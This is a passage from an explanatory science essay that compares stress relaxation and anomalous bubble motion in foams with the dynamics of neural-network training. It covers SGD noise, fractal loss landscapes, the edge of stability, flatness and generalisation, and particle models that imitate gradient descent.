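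A foam that doesn't ripen shows how much stress can relax without gas exchange between bubbles. In *Stress Relaxation Driven by Elementary Plastic Events in Non-Ageing Liquid Foams*, Schott, Dollet and colleagues (2026) made such foams from air saturated with perfluorohexane vapour and a mixture of surfactants. The mean bubble radius was 54 to 87 micrometres, and liquid made up 8.4% to 21.7% of the volume. They placed each foam between two plates, turned one plate relative to the other for eight minutes, then stopped the flow and observed the foam for one minute.

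The team used X-rays from the Swiss Light Source to image the foam in three dimensions every three seconds. They calculated the stress in different parts of the foam from the bubbles' shapes and the known surface tension, and counted how often bubbles gained or lost a neighbour. Because the outer part of a rotating plate moves faster than the inner part, one sample gave results for a range of shear rates up to about 0.01 per second.

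After the flow stopped, the stress fell exponentially to a residual value that was usually below the foam's yield stress. In the sample studied in most detail, the relaxation time was 1.50 ± 0.13 times the duration of a single rearrangement, which ranged from 8 to 12 seconds across the foams. The relaxation time didn't depend on the earlier shear rate. If long cascades of rearrangements had controlled the relaxation, it should have lasted longer after slower shear, as it does in some other soft solids. The stress and the number of rearrangements also fell together, so the relaxation seems to have consisted mostly of rearrangements already under way when the flow stopped.

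Drag probably determined the speed of this relaxation, since viscosity in the liquid and on the bubble surfaces controls how long a rearrangement lasts. Activation is an unlikely cause, because without ripening the foam had no obvious source of disturbances to trigger rearrangements. Drag can't explain the residual stress, but that stress fits the earlier interpretation that the foam had settled in an energy minimum.

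Schott and colleagues favour an explanation of the residual stress's size based on the directions in which stress acts. A flowing foam carries shear stress and also stresses that push or pull along the flow. Suppose the foam stops rearranging when the combined stress, the square root of the sum of the squared components, falls to 1. If the shear stress is 1 and the other component is 0.5 when the flow stops, and both shrink in proportion, the shear stress settles at about 0.89. Faster flow gives the other component a larger share, so less shear stress remains. An existing theory predicts this pattern along with an exponential decay.

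Schott and colleagues cite the PNAS paper only among other work on the power-law rheology of ripening foams, and their experiment doesn't test its main claim. Their results do give a reason for caution about soft-particle simulations. When they reanalysed several such simulations from other groups, they found that the relaxation time depended on the shear rate in a way it did not in their foams. The Penn model differs from those simulations in its rules and driving, but it also treats bubbles as soft spheres.

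Bubbles in the real, sheared foam gained contacts as the stress relaxed, whereas bubbles in the scrambled simulation at first lost them. Shearing had pulled the real bubbles slightly apart, while scrambling had pushed many of the simulated bubbles on top of one another.

### How close real foams come to continuous motion

Gopal and Durian's steady-shear experiments show that a real foam can change from avalanches to continuous motion. Bubbles rearranged in separate events at low shear rates, but the events merged into a smooth flow at around 0.5 per second. The foam's yield strain was 0.05, so shearing at this rate brings each part to the point of yielding every 0.1 seconds, which is also how long a rearrangement lasts. This supports the model's general idea that motion becomes continuous when a system is driven faster than it can relax.

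Ripening drives a foam much more gently. In the same shaving foam at rest, each site rearranged about every 20 seconds, and a rearrangement took about 0.1 seconds. Dividing 0.1 seconds by the foam's age of about 6,000 seconds gives a rough estimate of the Deborah number, 2 × 10⁻⁵. The simulated foam moves in avalanches at this value and at one ten times higher, so shaving foam seems to belong to the low-drag regime. The comparison is approximate because shaving foam is much drier than the simulated foam.

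A foam like Schott's might reach the other regime. Rearrangements in Schott's foams last about a hundred times longer than those in Gopal and Durian's foam, probably because the surfactants make the bubble surfaces more rigid. If a foam with similar surfactants ripened as fast as shaving foam, rearrangements lasting about 10 seconds would begin at each site every 20 seconds or so, and many would overlap. X-ray images could then show whether the bubbles keep moving and whether the path still winds at large distances. The surfactants might also slow the gas exchange, so the experimenters would have to measure the ripening rate.

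More liquid might also help, but its effect isn't clear. *Size distribution dependence of collective relaxation dynamics in a two-dimensional wet foam* reports that collective rearrangements in single-layer foams lasted longer as the liquid content approached the point where the packing loses its rigidity. Schott and colleagues saw the opposite trend for single rearrangements, which were shortest in their wettest foam. Even that foam had less liquid than the 25% in the Penn simulation.

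### The cortex of living cells

The actin cortex is a thin mesh of protein filaments under the surface of an animal cell. Motor proteins called myosins pull on the filaments, and the mesh constantly breaks down and re-forms. Crocker, Shi, Reich and others studied the cortex's motion in 2019 and 2021 using arrays of microposts, flexible pillars that bend when a cell attached to them pulls. They observed heavy-tailed fluctuations in the cortex and abrupt shifts that they call cytoquakes.

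In the 2026 talk, Crocker describes both foams and the cortex as super-diffusive, with displacements that don't follow a bell curve. Both also have power-law rheology. Crocker groups them as "tunable matter", but adds that the cortex presumably evolves on "a very different energy landscape".

It isn't obvious that the cortex has an energy landscape in the same sense as a foam. At fixed bubble sizes, the forces in the bubble model are the slopes of a single energy function, so they do no net work if the bubbles move around and return to where they started. A motor that burns fuel can do work on every lap. Take a point with coordinates *x* and *y* and the force

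*F* = (−*x* − *cy*, −*y* + *cx*)

The terms without *c* pull the point towards the centre and can be derived from an energy function. The terms with *c* push it around the centre, doing work equal to 2π*c* in one anticlockwise lap at distance 1. No energy function of *x* and *y* can produce this force, because the energy would have to change by 2π*c* with each lap even though the point returns to the same place.

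Foams are driven, as cells are, because ripening supplies energy from outside the bubbles' motion. They differ from cells in that ripening changes the bubbles' radii according to a known rule, and the radii determine the energy landscape at each moment. A similar description of a cell might be possible with added variables for the state of each motor and filament. To test that description, researchers would need to measure forces as well as movements and check whether the forces are the slopes of a single function.

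Similar statistics can appear in systems that have no physical energy to measure. Rodriguez Cruz applied the same high-dimensional analysis to stock prices, treating each price as a coordinate, and found a parallel between the motion of individual stocks and that of emulsion droplets. Stocks don't press on one another like droplets, and traders can react to news that affects many stocks at once. The parallel may mean that systems with many interacting parts often produce occasional large, collective moves. If so, finding the same moves in the cortex would be weak evidence that it moves toward lower energy.

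## Measurements on neural networks during training

A network is easier to track than an emulsion, because the computer that trains it can record every parameter and calculate the loss at any point. Researchers have measured the motion of networks using several of the same quantities that the Penn group used for foam, including mean squared displacement and the winding of the path. Early in training, networks move super-diffusively along winding paths, much as the foam does. The resemblance weakens later, because the exponents change and large networks end up close to the bottom of their loss landscape.

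### Slowing down without barriers

Physicists compared neural networks with glasses years before the Penn group compared them with foam. In *Comparing Dynamics* (2018), Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues trained several networks on standard collections of small images, including MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's photographs. One network had about 60,000 parameters and another about 20 million. In most cases, the researchers kept training the network long after it classified every training image correctly.

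The loss stayed roughly level at first, then fell about in proportion to the logarithm of time, and finally levelled off near zero. During the fall the networks aged, meaning that the longer they had trained, the longer they took to move a given distance. One network, a single wide layer of 10,000 units, slowed down in the same way as the others, even though this design probably lacks the barriers that are often suspected of causing aging in glasses. The group concluded that networks slow down because more and more directions become nearly flat, which leaves little slope to follow.

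This is similar to the Penn group's account of the damped foam, which also moves slowly without crossing barriers. The glass that Baity-Jesi and colleagues used for comparison is the *p*-spin model, a standard theoretical model in which many variables interact at random. After sudden cooling, it also slows down because of flat directions rather than barriers, at least on the timescales a simulation can reach. Slow motion without barriers therefore doesn't distinguish foams and networks from every kind of glass.

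The networks reached almost zero loss and then diffused around the bottom of the landscape, whereas the glass model stayed among the highest and widest minima and went on ageing. When the group divided the networks' mean squared displacement by the strength of the SGD noise, the curves for different starting times nearly coincided, so the motion had become steady apart from the changing noise. In a much smaller network, with 10 hidden units instead of 10,000, the loss stuck well above zero and the motion looked like that of a glass.

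### How the path winds

Two years later, in *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks*, Chen, Qu and Gong (2020) measured exponents that can be compared with the foam's. They trained image networks of 14 to 110 layers, with and without shortcut connections that let a signal skip layers. Their main example was a 14-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD for about 24,000 steps, using 1,024 images per step and a learning rate of 0.1.

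The researchers measured displacements within windows of 1,000 steps that began at different stages of training. In the early windows, the mean squared displacement grew more slowly than in ordinary diffusion over short times and faster over longer ones. This super-diffusion gradually faded. From about step 21,000 the exponent was 0.78, which is sub-diffusion. When the elapsed time increased tenfold, the mean squared displacement grew only about 6-fold, compared with 24-fold in the simulated foam. The number of images per step had little effect on the early exponent.

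Chen and colleagues also plotted squared distance against path length, as the Penn group did. The slope gave fractal dimensions from 1.32 to 2.67, depending on the length of the stretch and the stage of training. That range includes both the foam's 1.45 and the 2 of a random walk. At a dimension of 1.32, a network that gets three times as far from its starting point travels about 4 times the path length, and at 2.67 it travels about 19 times. A dimension above 2 means that the network keeps doubling back, as anything confined to a small region would. How well the foam agrees with networks therefore depends a good deal on which part of training is used for the comparison.

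A simpler kind of motion could produce some of the same pattern. Suppose a network rattles across a smooth valley while drifting steadily along its floor. Once the rattling has reached its full width, the mean squared displacement after τ steps is

*A* + *v*²τ²

where *A* comes from the rattling and *v* is the drift speed. With *A* = 1 and *v* = 0.01, it is 1.01 after 10 steps, 2 after 100 and 10 after 300. The first interval looks like sub-diffusion, and the second looks like super-diffusion with an exponent of about 1.5, although the valley has no fractal structure at all.

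To support a fractal explanation, Chen and colleagues built a two-dimensional model with ordinary bell-curve noise. On a fractal surface, the moving point was super-diffusive while descending and sub-diffusive after entering a wide minimum. In a smooth bowl its exponent was close to 2, and on a scrambled surface it got stuck. A fractal landscape can therefore produce this motion, but the bowl result doesn't rule out the possibility that rattling and drifting in a long valley produces it too. The researchers caution that they didn't derive the model from a network.

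The direct evidence of a fractal loss landscape is also limited. Early in training, the mean squared difference in loss between two points on the path grew as the distance to the power 1.8. On a perfectly smooth slope, the power would be 2.

At a learning rate of 0.001, the early exponent was 2, so the network moved in nearly straight lines. A thousand steps at 0.001 take a network only about as far downhill as ten steps at 0.1, so the researchers may have seen a shorter piece of a similar path. The result may therefore not be comparable to the strongly damped foam, although a higher ξ also means a smaller learning rate for the same time step. In the foam, drag changes the path itself, because ripening alters the landscape while the bubbles respond.

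### Rough landscapes and deterministic motion

Gong later extended the fractal explanation in work that is probably the closest counterpart to the foam simulation, because it also uses no random kicks. In *Optimization on multifractal loss landscapes*, Ly and Gong (2025) ran plain gradient descent on an artificial surface whose roughness varied from place to place. They described the roughness with an exponent *H*. Over a short distance *d*, typical differences in height grow as *d* to the power *H*. Halving the distance shrinks the difference to 81% of its value where *H* is 0.3 and to 62% where *H* is 0.7, compared with 50% on a smooth slope. Ly and Gong call such a surface multifractal, the word the Penn group used for the floors of the foam's canyons.

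With a large enough learning rate, gradient descent moved past the nearest minimum, crossing the surface super-diffusively and then wandering sub-diffusively within one basin, much as the networks in the 2020 study did. It moved more slowly in smoother basins, where most of the flatter minima were, and so tended to stay in them. The minima formed clusters whose size followed a power law. This clustering is reminiscent of the low-energy minima along the foam's canyons, but the dimensions can't be compared directly because points on a two-dimensional surface can't have a dimension as high as the foam's 2.5.

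All these measurements of motion come from the artificial surface. To study real networks, Ly and Gong trained VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. After 1, 10 and 20 passes through the data, they calculated the loss on a grid of 257 by 257 points in a plane through the network's current position. The planes contained a range of roughness exponents, which extended towards smoother values as training went on. Eight combinations of network, data and training method gave similar results. This is reasonable evidence of uneven roughness, but each plane covers two random directions out of millions, and the network's path doesn't lie in it.

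The causes of the irregular motion also differ, although neither system needs random sampling to produce it. On Ly and Gong's surface, the motion depends on steps large enough to overshoot. When they made the steps small, the loss fell steadily until gradient descent stopped in a nearby minimum. The steps in the foam simulation closely follow a continuous path, and ripening keeps the foam from stopping.

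Researchers are still working out how rough real loss landscapes are and why. In *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation* (2022), Ma, Kunin and colleagues proposed that loss landscapes have structure at several scales partly because training data are uneven. They built a two-layer example in which data of different magnitudes produced separate scales in the loss. In *Multifractal Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, Török and Bartha have since addressed the main weakness of the two-dimensional slices with a method that probes the loss in different directions and over different distances along the path that training takes.

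There is also evidence for a much simpler picture. Bu, Xu and Mao (2026), in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, report that training becomes weakly convex after a short initial period, so the loss behaves roughly as it would in a bowl and can be predicted from the learning rates. Small-scale roughness could still exist and make the path wind, but if a bowl is enough to predict the loss, the roughness may have little effect on how quickly the network descends.

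### Where the randomness in SGD comes from

Gradient descent can be irregular without noise, but most developers train with SGD, which adds some. The noise arises because different training examples give different gradients. In the one-parameter formula *y* = *wx*, the best compromise between the two training examples is *w* = 1.6, where their gradients have opposite signs. If the target at *x* = 2 were 4 instead of 3, *w* = 2 would fit both examples exactly, both gradients would be zero there, and SGD would leave *w* unchanged. SGD therefore has little noise once a network fits all its data almost perfectly, unless the developers keep altering the images or labels.

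Averaging over more examples also reduces the noise. The variance of the gradient estimated from a batch of *S* randomly chosen examples is proportional to 1/*S*, so using four times as many examples halves the typical error. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026), a review, describes the learning rate divided by the batch size as an effective temperature. This approximation works best when both are small.

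Heat at a uniform temperature jostles a particle equally in every direction, but SGD noise is often strongest in the directions where the loss curves most, and it changes as the network's parameters change. The network may therefore keep circulating through its parameter space after the loss has levelled off. A system in thermal equilibrium has no such circulation on average.

Researchers have long disagreed over whether the noise is heavy-tailed. Simsekli and colleagues proposed that it is, and that rare, very large kicks help a network jump out of narrow valleys. Others found bell-curve noise early in training. Chen and colleagues fitted the gradients in their main example with a family of distributions whose shape parameter is 2 for a bell curve and smaller for heavier tails. The value was 1.09 in the first thousand steps and 1.58 in the last thousand. However, these gradients include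 the slope of the landscape as well as the noise. The fit also seems to pool gradients from many parameters, and a mixture of narrow and wide bell curves can look heavy-tailed even if no single parameter's gradients are.

Even when the distribution has heavy tails, the sampling may not be their source. Suppose a small displacement either doubles or shrinks to a quarter at each step, with equal chances. Over ten steps it usually shrinks, but about once in a thousand tries it doubles every time and becomes 1,024 times as large. Repeated multiplication by modest random factors can thus produce extreme values, and SGD multiplies displacements this way when the curvature varies between batches. Huang and Deng note that in language models, researchers have instead attributed heavy tails to word frequencies, since a few words are very common and most are rare. The dispute has not been resolved.

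Heavy-tailed noise can be useful even if SGD doesn't produce it naturally. Wang and Rhee (2025), in *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape*, added such noise to training and limited the length of each step. A wide valley then takes several large jumps to escape, while a narrow one may take only one. The typical escape time grows as

(1/η)^(*J*(α − 1) + 1)

where η is the learning rate, *J* is the number of jumps needed and α is the tail exponent of the noise. With η = 0.01 and α = 1.5, the formula gives 1,000 steps for one jump, 10,000 for two and 100,000 for three, apart from constant factors. Training therefore spends nearly all its time in the widest valleys. In experiments on real networks, the method found flatter minima and did better on new data than ordinary SGD.

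Heavy tails would also match a different foam from the one Penn Engineering compares to deep learning. In the simulations, they are clearest in the low-drag foam, which moves in avalanches. The comparison is with the continuously moving foam, which supposedly resembles deep learning because it stays out of the valleys.

### The edge of stability

Gradient descent with learning rate η becomes unstable in a valley whose curvature exceeds 2/η, which is 20 when the learning rate is 0.1. Neural networks often train right at this limit. When each step uses all the training data, the largest curvature usually rises to about 2/η and hovers there, while the loss fluctuates from step to step but falls in the long run. Researchers call this the edge of stability.

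If the curvature were fixed, the network would fly out of the valley once it crossed the limit. In a network, however, the curvature changes from place to place. Consider a valley with the loss

*V* = ½ *g*(*y*) *x*²

where *x* measures the distance from the floor, *y* the position along the valley, and *g* the curvature across it. The slope along the valley is ½*g*′(*y*)*x*², where *g*′ is the rate at which the curvature changes with *y*. It is negligible while *x* is small. When the curvature passes 2/η, *x* swings from side to side with growing amplitude, and the slope along the valley grows with the square of the swing. It pushes the network towards smaller *g*, where the swings die down again. Huang and Deng describe a more general version of this explanation, in which the terms that stabilise training are the cubic ones in an expansion of the loss.

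Ly and Gong describe another way the same behaviour can arise. On their multifractal surface, but not on surfaces with uniform roughness, the largest curvature settled at or just above 2/η over more than a tenfold range of learning rates. They also showed that two nearby copies of the moving point separate when the curvature exceeds this limit, for the same reason that a single point overshoots by more at each step. Gradient descent at the edge of stability is therefore often close to chaotic.

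The foam has no counterpart to the edge of stability. The Penn group chose time steps that keep the simulation below the stability limit, and a real foam moves continuously, without steps. If the edge of stability turns out to be an important reason why networks end up where they do, that reason can't apply to a real foam.

### Do flat regions generalise better?

The idea that flat regions are good for generalisation is much older than the comparison with foam. In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that in a flat minimum the parameters don't need to be very precise, so the network is in effect simpler and less likely to have fitted chance features of the training data. Keskar and colleagues revived the idea in 2017, when they found that networks trained with small batches, which make training noisier, tended to end in flatter minima and do better on new data than those trained with large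 batches.

In the same year, Dinh and colleagues objected that one can change the flatness of a minimum without changing the network's predictions. Take the formula *y* = *w*₂*w*₁*x*, with one training example in which *x* and *y* are both 1, and let the loss be half the squared error. Both *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 1 and *w*₁ = 10, *w*₂ = 0.1 fit the example perfectly, and they make the same prediction for every other *x*. But the largest curvature is

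*w*₁² + *w*₂²

which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second. If the sharper version generalises just as well, as it must, curvature alone can't explain generalisation. Many real networks allow the same kind of rescaling between layers.

The objection is weaker if the question is where training goes. At a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent can stay at the first setting but not at the second, whose curvature is five times the limit. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) similarly argue in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that the ordinary curvature governs the motion of SGD, even if it is a poor tool for studying generalisation. The problem doesn't arise in the bubble model, because the coordinates are physical positions, and stretching some while shrinking others would change the forces between bubbles.

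More recent work has questioned whether SGD prefers flat regions in the first place. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, solved a model in which one can calculate exactly where training should end. The model is a deep linear network, a stack of layers that only multiply and add, and it has infinitely many equally good solutions with different curvatures. At small learning rates, they argue, SGD in effect minimises

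*L* + (η/4) · (average squared length of the batch gradients)

where *L* is the loss on all the data. Among solutions with the same *L*, it therefore favours the one where gradients fluctuate least between batches. That solution is the flattest only if the errors in the training labels are equally large in every output.

An example with two inputs, two outputs and two layers shows that limiting the fluctuations can conflict with minimizing the sum of the curvatures. Each output should equal its own input, so in each of two separate channels the two layers' weights must multiply to 1. If the label errors have the same typical size in both outputs, SGD makes all four weights 1, and the sum of the curvatures is 8, the lowest possible. If the errors in the second output are ten times as large, SGD limits the fluctuations by giving that output a last-layer weight of about 0.84, so that less of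 its error reaches the first layer. The last-layer weight for the first output rises to about 2.7. The sum of the curvatures is then 18.7, more than twice the minimum, although the task and the network are the same.

Xu and colleagues found the same tendency in experiments with several kinds of network, including transformers, the design behind most language models. In the linear network, the sharpening stopped when they switched from SGD to gradient descent on all the data, as the theory predicts. They suggest text could produce such an imbalance because words like "the" are often easier to predict than nouns and verbs. The theory assumes small learning rates, so it doesn't explain the edge of stability, and larger steps might restore a preference for flatness.

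The link between flatness and generalisation is not universal either. Wang and Rhee cite growing evidence that methods that seek flat minima help in practice across many tasks, including language tasks. But Tang et al. (2025), in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, report that standard measures of sharpness, which often work well for image networks, are nearly useless for predicting how well large language models generalise. They found that the distribution of a model's curvatures, which follows a power law, was a better predictor. Flatness thus seems to be a useful guide for some networks and some ways of measuring it, but it is too unreliable to be a general explanation of deep learning that also applies to foams.

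### Noise as a force towards flat regions

Where SGD does favour flat regions, noise can be the cause even if the loss gives no reason to go there. In the valley *V* = ½*g*(*y*)*x*², the loss is zero all along the floor. Steady random kicks of strength *T* keep *x* moving, and its average square is *T*/*g*. Putting this into the slope along the valley gives an average force that is the same as if the floor had the height

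*V*eff = (*T*/2) · ln *g*(*y*)

(Di Carlo and colleagues leave out the factor of one half, but this doesn't affect their argument.) The noise therefore pushes the network towards the part of the valley with the lowest curvature, and the push disappears when the noise does. Physicists call this an entropic force, and it arises because the network has more room to move in the wide part of the valley.

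Even a modest force of this kind can be decisive when there are many dimensions. If the curvature across the valley quadruples in one direction, the network is half as likely to be at that point. If it quadruples in 100 directions, the probability falls by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

Di Carlo and colleagues looked for this effect in image networks trained on CIFAR-10. They trained the same type of network several times from different starting points, then searched for low-loss paths between the trained networks. To find each path, they placed a chain of points between two networks, linked the points as if with springs and moved them towards lower loss. The loss along these paths was often lower than at the ends, so there was no barrier, but the curvature rose sharply away from both ends.

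The group next placed a network inside such a path and trained it with SGD, returning it to the path after every 15 steps. It drifted back to the nearer end, where the curvature was lower, even though the loss rose slightly on the way. It drifted faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates, as expected of a force produced by noise. The group then had pairs of networks share the early part of training before separating them. The loss barrier between the final networks shrank as the shared period grew, but the rise in curvature between them persisted for longer. A 110-layer ResNet behaved similarly on CIFAR-100, a harder image dataset.

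This is good evidence that noise can confine a network to a flat region. The method of finding paths may favour some over others, although straight paths between related networks showed the same rise in curvature. Di Carlo and colleagues also suggest, but didn't test, that such confinement keeps networks away from solutions that generalise badly.

Entropic forces can't explain why the simulated foam stays in flat regions, because no random forces act on its bubbles. In this respect, the behavior Di Carlo and colleagues found in networks trained with SGD is more like that of a cooling glass, held back by narrowing canyons, than that of a foam. Both the network and the glass fail to enter a region because random motion rarely leads into it.

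### Flat at high energy and flat at low loss

The flat regions where the Penn group says foam stays are well above the minima. A strongly damped foam stays there because ripening moves the minima faster than the foam can reach them. If ripening stopped, the foam would slide down until it came to rest.

A large network can be in a flat region at the very bottom of the loss landscape, where Baity-Jesi and colleagues saw networks diffuse at almost zero loss. Huang and Deng describe Nguyen's proof that, for certain networks with far more parameters than they need, all the points below any chosen level of loss form a single connected region, so the best solutions aren't in isolated valleys. If a developer removes the noise from training by using all the data at every step, the loss of a network in this flat region won't necessarily fall further, because it is already near the lowest possible value.

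Jammed bubbles have no such region at zero energy, and the low parts of their landscape are the crowded canyon floors. Flat regions therefore tend to lie higher in the foam's landscape, whereas in a large network's landscape they are often low.

This weakens the explanation that Riggleman gave to Penn Engineering, in which both systems benefit from avoiding the deepest valleys. Although fitting the training data too closely can make a network worse on new data, very large networks often fit it almost perfectly and still generalise. As Huang and Deng explain, the error on new data can rise to a peak when a network has just enough parameters to fit its training data, then fall again as the network grows further. These very large networks are already near the bottom of the loss landscape, so staying above it can't be what helps them generalise.

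A weaker parallel between foams and neural networks remains. Both can move for a long time through regions with many nearly flat directions without having to cross barriers. The *p*-spin glass does this too, and it stays high in its landscape, as the viscous foam does and the large networks don't. The network with 10 hidden units most resembles a jammed foam in having too few parameters to satisfy every constraint, and it behaved like a glass.

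A network partway through training resembles the viscous foam more closely, because its loss is still high and its motion can be super-diffusive. So does a language model that sees most of its training text only once and stops before fitting all of it. But their descent is temporary, whereas ripening keeps raising the foam's energy for as long as the foam lasts. Training a network on data that keep changing could imitate ripening, because the loss would never have time to reach zero. If the resemblance to foam is real, changing the data faster should act like stronger drag and make the network's path straighter over short distances, though still winding over long ones.

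## Particle models that follow learning algorithms

A foam would follow stochastic gradient descent if only a random subset of its contacts pushed at each step. Physicists at New York University have simulated a packing of spheres that moves this way, which lets them change the noise without changing the energy landscape. Random sampling steers the spheres towards flatter regions of the landscape, as it often does in neural networks. But a ripening foam has no random sampling, and it lacks most of what allows other physical systems to learn a task.

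### Spheres that follow SGD

Zhang and Martiniani (2024), in *Absorbing state dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, started from self-supervised learning, in which a network learns to tell images apart without labels. The network's responses to an image and its distorted copies form a cloud in the space of possible responses, and training pushes the clouds of different images apart. They replaced each cloud with a sphere in three-dimensional space. Overlapping spheres represent clouds that the network might confuse, and the total overlap energy represents the loss.

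A batch is a random selection of overlapping pairs. At each step, the computer picks each overlapping pair with probability *b*, the batch fraction, and moves its two spheres apart by equal distances along the line between their centres. If *b* = 1, every overlapping pair moves, and this is plain gradient descent. In a real network, SGD changes the parameters, which moves the clouds, but in the model it changes the positions directly, so the positions correspond to the parameters, as in the comparison with foam.

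Physicists already had a similar model, called biased random organisation, which grew out of work on particles in a repeatedly sheared liquid. It moves every overlapping pair at every step, but by a random distance between 0 and ε. The two processes are nearly the same when the steps are small, because motion over many small steps depends mainly on the average kick and its variance. The random kicks have an average of ε/2 and a variance of ε²/12. If SGD moves each sphere of a chosen pair by *s*, the average is *bs* and the variance is *b*(1 − *b*)*s*². Both match when

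*b* = 3/4 and *s* = 2ε/3

In the simulations, the spheres' mean squared displacements after 10,000 steps agreed for small kicks.

Both processes also have a threshold density. Below it, the spheres settle into an arrangement without overlaps and stop moving, much as SGD loses its noise once a network fits all its data. Above it, some overlap always remains and the spheres keep moving. As the steps get smaller, the threshold for both processes approaches the point where spheres fill about 64% of the space, whatever the batch fraction. This is about the density at which a random packing of equal spheres jams. A crystal can fill 74% of the space, but SGD doesn't reach one from a random start.

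Near the threshold, the time the spheres take to settle scales as their distance from the threshold raised to the power −1.08, so halving the distance roughly doubles the time. This is the exponent of the Manna class, a known family of models. Zhang and Martiniani took the exponents from earlier work and showed that their data are consistent with them, which is weaker evidence than measuring the exponents independently. Results for plain gradient descent were also consistent with these exponents, so the shared threshold probably has more to do with how spheres pack than with SGD.

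The simulated foam is also above its threshold, which is higher than that of the spheres, at about 72%, because small bubbles fit into the gaps between large ones. But under plain gradient descent, the spheres come to rest on both sides of their threshold, with some overlap left above it. Sampling keeps the spheres moving under SGD, whereas a foam needs ripening to keep moving.

### Which kinds of noise favour flat regions

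To measure flatness, Zhang and Martiniani gave every sphere a small random shift, typically about 3% of its radius, and averaged the rise in energy over 4,000 such shifts. Above the threshold, smaller batches led SGD to flatter regions.

They compared this with random coordinate descent, which picks random spheres instead of random pairs and moves each one down the slope of the total energy. With this method, smaller batches led to sharper regions of the same landscape, so randomness alone doesn't produce a preference for flatness.

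The two bubbles on the closed loop illustrate one reason for the difference. SGD samples one contact at a time, so the bubbles jitter even at the minimum. Random coordinate descent picks one bubble and counts the pushes from both sides, which cancel at the minimum, so the bubble stays where it is. Its noise therefore vanishes at any minimum, however sharp, while SGD's noise persists and can move the system out of a narrow valley. This explains why random coordinate descent is not biased toward flat regions, but not why it ends in sharper ones as the batches shrink.

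In *Emergent universal long-range structure in random-organizing systems*, Anand, Zhang and Martiniani (2025) extended the test to about 318,000 particles in two dimensions. Higher learning rates also led to flatter regions, as in many neural networks. Making the two particles in a pair move by equal and opposite amounts, instead of deciding separately whether each one moves, had the same effect. A formula based on their theory predicted these results without adjustable parameters.

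Equal and opposite moves also even out the packing over long distances. They leave a pair's centre of mass in place, so large crowded or empty areas can't easily build up. Measuring the density in circles ten times as wide reduces its variance from place to place about 1,000-fold, compared with 100-fold when the particles move independently. Anand and colleagues link this evenness to the flatness of the regions that SGD reaches.

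They call the bias towards flat minima "a universal hallmark" of high-dimensional landscapes, which goes too far. Random coordinate descent moves over the same kind of landscape and has the opposite bias. Xu and colleagues found that even SGD can be biased towards sharper solutions in linear networks when the label errors are uneven. The evidence better supports the conclusion that particles and networks can respond similarly to the same kind of noise.

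In the foam, every contact pushes at every step, which corresponds to a batch fraction of 1. Anand and colleagues found the least flat regions at that end of the range, so their results can't explain why a damped foam stays in flat regions. The Penn group could test whether sampling noise matters in foam by having only a random subset of contacts push at each step of their simulation. If the foam then moved into flatter regions, sampling noise would have an effect beyond that of ripening.

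### Gradient descent with sideways kicks

Crocker's toy model of gradient descent adds noise differently, through heavy-tailed kicks across the direction of travel. The only public description appears to be one sentence in the abstract of the March 2026 talk, which gives no equations or exponents.

In a simple version, the computer would find the steepest downhill direction at each step and move the point a short way along it. It would then draw a random kick for every dimension, independently of all earlier kicks, from a distribution in which very large values are rare but not negligible. Before applying the kick, it would remove the part that points uphill or downhill. Suppose that downhill is along the first of three axes, the downhill step is 0.1 and the kick is (0.3, −0.2, 5). The first number in the kick becomes zero, so the point moves by (0.1, −0.2, 5) in total.

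Ordinary bell-curve noise would not be enough if the point drifted steadily in one direction. Its mean squared displacement after τ steps would be

σ²τ + *v*²τ²

where σ² is the variance of the sideways kicks and *v* is the drift per step. The exponent would rise gradually from 1 to 2. If it were 1.38 in the middle of a 60-fold range of times, it would go from about 1.07 at one end to 1.83 at the other. The droplets in the transparent emulsion had a nearly steady exponent of 1.38 over a range that wide.

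Heavy-tailed kicks can produce a steadier exponent. Suppose the chance of a kick longer than *s* falls as *s* to the power −1.45. With ten times as many kicks, the largest is typically about 4.9 times as long, so its squared length is about 24 times as large. The largest kicks account for much of the distance travelled, so the typical squared displacement also grows about 24-fold, as in the low-drag foam. The path has a fractal dimension of 1.45. Heavy-tailed kicks can produce these results even on a smooth slope, as long as the downhill drift is small or keeps changing direction.

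In this version, the exponent comes directly from the chosen tail, whereas in the two-dimensional model by Chen and colleagues, the anomalous motion came from the landscape. A super-diffusive, winding path is therefore not enough to determine what caused it.

If such motion is as common on high-dimensional landscapes as Crocker suggests, that would partly explain why the mathematics of deep learning suits foams. The resemblance would be real but would reveal little specific to either system. However, a single toy model is weak evidence for such a general claim, and a stronger case would need runs on several landscapes.

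Other measurements could still distinguish the systems. Independent kicks would not by themselves make neighbouring particles move together, but the most mobile droplets in the emulsion formed clusters. Heavy-tailed kicks alone also do not explain a preference for flat regions. In Wang and Rhee's simulations, SGD with such noise jumped between all the minima, narrow and wide, unless they limited the length of each step.

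### Tunable matter

Crocker's definition of tunable matter requires only local rules that together lower a global cost function, so it includes foams. Andrea Liu, a physicist at Penn, uses a narrower definition. *Tunable matter as a unifying paradigm for biological function*, an abstract by Liu, Shang and colleagues including Crocker, describes collections of varied components whose interactions can be adjusted individually to serve a collective function.

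Liu's definition involves two sets of variables, physical and tunable. In a protein, the physical variables are the positions of the amino acids, which settle into a state of low free energy. The tunable variables are the types of amino acid at each point in the chain, which evolution adjusts so that the folded protein does something useful. Liu calls this a double optimisation in *Tunable Matter for Life*, a talk from January 2026.

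Foam fits the first half of this description better than the second. The bubbles' positions are physical variables, and they change in ways that lower the energy. The radii are the closest thing to tunable variables, since they differ from bubble to bubble, affect how strongly each pair interacts, and change through local gas exchange. But nothing connects the rule for this ripening to a function. The examples in Liu's talk include proteins, tissues, tumours and the cell cortex, but not foam.

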